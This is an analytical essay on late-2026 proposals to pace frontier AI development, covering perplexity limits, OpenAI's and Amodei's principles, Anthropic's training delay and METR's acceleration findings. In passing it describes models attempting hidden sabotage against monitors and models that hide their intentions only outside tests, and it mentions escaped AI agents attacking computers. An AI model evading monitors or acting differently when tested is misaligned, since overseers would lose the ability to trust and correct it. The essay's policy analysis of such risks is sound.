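Trump rejected the slowdown within days. He said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and called fear of AI a "hoax". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. They may expect the regulation to help them, as The American Conservative does. Or each company may accept a rule that applies to all of them, even though following it alone would put it at a disadvantage. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead in AI, nothing else would matter. A government that believes this has little reason to exempt a slowdown from antitrust law.

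The administration preferred companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. None of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI.

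Still, the accord had some effect. OpenAI cited it in November as a reason for admitting its four assessors. Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September, and he suspected it was using the accord to replace that pledge. A weak agreement can make it easier to abandon a stronger promise, but without the accord, OpenAI might have admitted no assessors.

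China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. But on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

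An incident channel could help Beijing decide, for example, whether an attack on Chinese computers by a swarm of escaped American AI agents was deliberate. The channel doesn't require either country to slow down or admit inspectors. Amodei had suggested sharing information about incidents with Beijing, so the governments took up one of the easiest parts of his third step while Trump was rejecting the slowdown it was meant to support.

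## Limits on capability and speed proposed in November 2026

People at the labs asked for a slowdown in November, even though President Trump had rejected one in September. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence division, warned that people might be unable to control superintelligence. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs measure progress by perplexity and agree on a level that none would pass until monitoring improved. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, and Dario Amodei asked for a law limiting how fast AI can help build its successors. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

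### Wang's warning and Meta's earlier language

Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people's actions over the next year would have great consequences. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his reasons. He thinks AI models already have the intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field, and lack only specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of completely unconstrained self-improvement, or of an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are.

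Wang's main evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said on 20 November that he had found the proof with Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that it had passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid. According to ETV Bharat, Wang argued that AI could soon automate AI research because the research is much less intellectually demanding than such a proof. But mathematicians can check a proof by reasoning alone, while AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. AI research could therefore take longer to automate even if it is less demanding, and Wang himself named experimentation as a remaining gap.

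In 2025, Meta had been optimistic about the same prospect. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was coming into sight and that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, and his main worry was who would direct the technology. He has defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Wang now called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. Wang's stated aim of giving everyone more agency was much the same as Zuckerberg's in 2025.

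Wang wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path", but as The Free Press Journal notes, he didn't say whether Meta was on it. The next day, he pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse assistant and signed the White House accord, and that Zuckerberg had called for labs to use most of their computing power for customers. None of this commits Meta to anything new. His statement could still help a little in an assurance game, since a rival who denies that superintelligence is inevitable is slightly more likely to cooperate.

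### Pachocki's measure of progress

Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, says the company has long tracked the progress of its pre-training mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens (words or fragments of words), the formulas are:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pN) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

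Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4 to the four correct tokens in a sequence. Its log-perplexity is 0.80 and its perplexity is 2.24. If a better model raises the last two probabilities to 0.3 and 0.5, log-perplexity falls to 0.70 and perplexity to 2.02.

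That small difference is about the size of the gap between the level where OpenAI began to see transformative abilities and the level where it expects more. The table gives OpenAI's figures, measured on its own internal code. The third column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed or expects |
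| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

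Pachocki found the mathematical results alarming because they came so suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after one upgrade the models began to answer them one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027, although that field relies more on experiments. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve as quickly. His proposed limit would hold until work on them reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

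### Weaknesses of perplexity as a shared limit

Pachocki conceded that labs' scores are hard to compare, because they train and test on different data. They also divide text into tokens differently. If one lab's method splits a passage into 10% fewer tokens, its model can predict the whole passage equally well and still have a log-perplexity of 0.89 instead of 0.80. That 0.09 gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for a change in how text was divided into tokens after GPT-4.

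Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that part of the problem. But InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because its test text is private. A fair comparison would probably need an outside body to test every lab's models on a text that it keeps secret and that no lab has trained on.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training. Chain-of-thought reasoning, for example, makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. By Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly three years of progress, including OpenAI's first reasoning models. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, and this evidence suggests that a limit would have to rely heavily on them.

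Third, he conceded that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. A score of 0.70, for example, doesn't show whether a model can break into a bank. He acknowledged that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit might come too early or too late.

Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. Even a perfect model could not always predict what comes next in a text. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements near the floor to correspond to larger gains in intelligence, which makes a safe limit harder to choose.

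He didn't discuss how a limit would change the labs' incentives. Labs now try to make perplexity as low as possible, but a lab near the limit would want to report a higher number. It could, for instance, leave some kinds of text out of pre-training or submit an early version of the model for testing.

Perplexity has the advantage of reflecting better training methods as well as larger computers. A limit on the size of training runs would miss gains from better methods. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because more efficient use of computing power seems to explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

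### OpenAI's two principles

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles for common standards in the post OpenAI published on 30 November. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. These limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because Altman and Brockman think people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The second is that a lab should show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each capability threshold.

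In 2023, OpenAI had instead proposed limiting how much capability could grow each year. That limit would have let AI become arbitrarily capable, given enough years, whereas the new proposal would require a lab to stop at each threshold until its safeguards were good enough, however long that took. OpenAI's founders also argued in 2023 that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky, but Altman and Brockman now write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman admitting that this wasn't a natural position for him to be excited about.

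The first threshold would depend mainly on how well people can follow what a model is doing and why (its monitorability), because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. For example, a test could have models attempt 1,000 hidden acts of sabotage and require the monitors to catch 990. But models are also getting better at recognizing tests, and Pachocki expects this to continue. A model that hides its intentions only outside tests could pass.

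Altman expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress first, and thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. Society can't use perplexity to decide this, because most people are worse than language models at guessing the next word but still better at plenty of other things. The phrase "as human capabilities grow" is also unclear. If it includes what people can do with AI tools, each better model would help raise the limit on the next one.

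Three things are missing from the proposal:

- *A number.* Pachocki said what he expects at 0.68 to 0.70 but didn't propose it as the limit. Without comparable scores from other labs, nobody can tell whether a given number would stop OpenAI or one of its rivals first.
- *An enforcer.* OpenAI left the role of governments open. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's essay doesn't say what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it.
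- *A penalty.* A lab that crossed the limit would gain an advantage and lose only some of its reputation. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, that is unlikely to be enough.

OpenAI's promise never to give up human control has a similar gap, because the company itself would decide whether a particular system did so.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei had published his proposals a few hours earlier. In September, he had wanted companies to start with voluntary standards because legislation takes time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles:

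- *Risk assessments.* Companies assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training it or using it internally. They also publicly disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or outside organisations that they license must test frontier models.
- *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company admits assessors with roughly the access of an employee.
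- *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A significantly more capable model can't help develop future frontier models until a waiting period is over.
- *Pacing.* A model that reaches certain capability thresholds can't go ahead unless safety and security have improved to match.

Under the proposal, the government could block public releases and internal training or use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the CEO wanted federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the new rules.

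Amodei's pacing principle is close to OpenAI's second one, but he wants the government to enforce it, which makes the regulator's judgement very important. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could shut it off. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment isn't good enough.

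Anthropic's experience supports Lifland, since the company found in February that capability thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can count chips without first deciding whether a model is dangerous, and less research computing power should also slow the search for more efficient methods.

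Mowshowitz worries that companies could write risk assessments that meet legal requirements but disclose little. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's AI law and another for its own policy. He supports requiring such reports anyway, because they have sometimes revealed embarrassing or alarming problems at the labs.

He also thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that developers can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts they can do so without an international agreement, which the essay hardly mentions.

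Amodei called pausing "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would still find a pause undesirable if every relevant party joined. In January, Amodei had agreed with Demis Hassabis that he would support a pause if every competitor joined. His November objection about authoritarian states doesn't apply to a pause they join. His other two reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, would apply to any pause, so he may have become less willing to pause since January.

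### How a waiting period would slow self-improvement

Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Developers could still use AI to write code and filter data, as they already do. He suggests a waiting period so that people have time to study a new model before it helps build the next. It would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. Freedom Bunker reports that he compared the proposal to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

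Suppose, for illustration, that a newly trained model takes 160 days of research to produce its successor, and that each new model takes half as long as the one before. The table shows how many days pass between models if each has to wait before starting this research.

| Successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 160 | 174 | 220 | 250 |
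| Second | 80 | 94 | 140 | 170 |
| Third | 40 | 54 | 100 | 130 |
| Fourth | 20 | 34 | 80 | 110 |
| Fifth | 10 | 24 | 70 | 100 |
| Sixth | 5 | 19 | 65 | 95 |
| All six | 315 | 399 | 675 | 855 |

Without a wait, each cycle would be shorter than the last, and in theory any number of generations would fit into 320 days. No cycle can be shorter than the wait, so a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six and a 14-day wait about 26. A wait has the most effect when research is fastest. The 90-day wait makes the first cycle 56% longer and the sixth 19 times as long.

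The example exaggerates the delay, because labs could continue the research with older models during the wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they generously assume that the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement.

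Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the waiting period by making many small improvements. The company could also put more improvements into each generation, because a waiting period limits how often models can build successors but not how much better each successor is.

Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait for any newly trained model that advances the frontier, with safety work exempt. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period. In Lifland's model, applying a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

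The exemption for safety work may be hard to apply. Research on making a model follow instructions reliably can also make the model better at research, and for now Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

### What a six-week delay costs

Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. According to Global News, Anthropic used the time to move people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones until it could detect misuse better.

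*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the American frontier companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese models. The risk of falling behind China is therefore a weak argument against a delay of this length, and OpenAI and Google are the more immediate concern.

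These percentages assume that Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress. Lifland's model estimates that dangerous capabilities were delayed by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continued while the training run waited, so the run can use better methods when it starts. Both estimates could be roughly right, because a competitor could release a stronger model several weeks before Anthropic even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

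### Whether anyone can check the delay

Anthropic started trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after a share sale that raised a record $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei's announcement came 11 days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products as usual, including Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing.

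Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to prospective investors. Tech Trenches found it in the prospectus filed on 26 October, in which the company said it had recently chosen to delay pre-training "for more than a month" and listed this among the risks to its business. Because a false statement in a prospectus is legally risky, even this critic believes the company postponed something. But the filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public as a step towards pacing.

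The share price doesn't show whether the delay was costly. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the essay, and rose 15.9% on the day it came out to close at $106.45. But a major index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors may also have disregarded the delay because they already knew about it.

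A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway. Some evidence supports this. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, the last of them in September or October. If Anthropic was not going to start its next pre-training run immediately, the pause delayed it by less than six weeks. But Amodei says the company had planned to start in November, and another commenter replied that if the pause were only a cover for racing ahead, a whistleblower would probably say so.

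METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to settle the question by comparing the original plan with records of how the company used its chips. That would be a useful first test of Amodei's claim that embedded evaluators can verify a commitment to slow down.

### METR's evidence about Anthropic's speed

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. At that speed, six weeks of progress equals about 11 weeks at the old pace. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would have lost only about a quarter of the extra progress it gains from a year at the faster pace.

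The scores of the unreleased models make it hard to believe that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue this. Employees using the best of the unreleased models reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A rule that covered only commercial releases would therefore miss much of the acceleration that Amodei wants to limit.

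METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's overall estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

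METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public risk report from August and concluded that the report had, overall, understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

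Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its scaling policy, which is making two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year. METR found nearly two years of progress in one year, but it used a later period as its baseline. If progress in that period was already faster than in 2018–2024, the acceleration by Anthropic's standard would be even greater.

If Cotra is right, the policy's commitments on competitors matter now. But the November rankings make it doubtful that Anthropic has a significant lead, and nobody has shown that every close competitor is careful. Anthropic could therefore be past the threshold without being required by its own rules to delay, which is consistent with Amodei's description of the six weeks as voluntary.

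### Whether other labs slowed down

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI shelved one model in September but released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists the new Google and OpenAI models alongside Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, all released within the same few days.

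Meta said it was investing more in safety every day but didn't say it would train more slowly. News coverage up to early December reported no delay like Anthropic's at Google, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese labs.

Release dates are weak evidence of whether training has slowed, however. Labs had probably done most of the work on the November models before Amodei's first essay in September, so a slowdown that began that autumn might not affect releases until 2027. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 while its next pre-training run was on hold. Unless a company discloses a delay, as Anthropic did, outsiders may not notice one until its next model is late.
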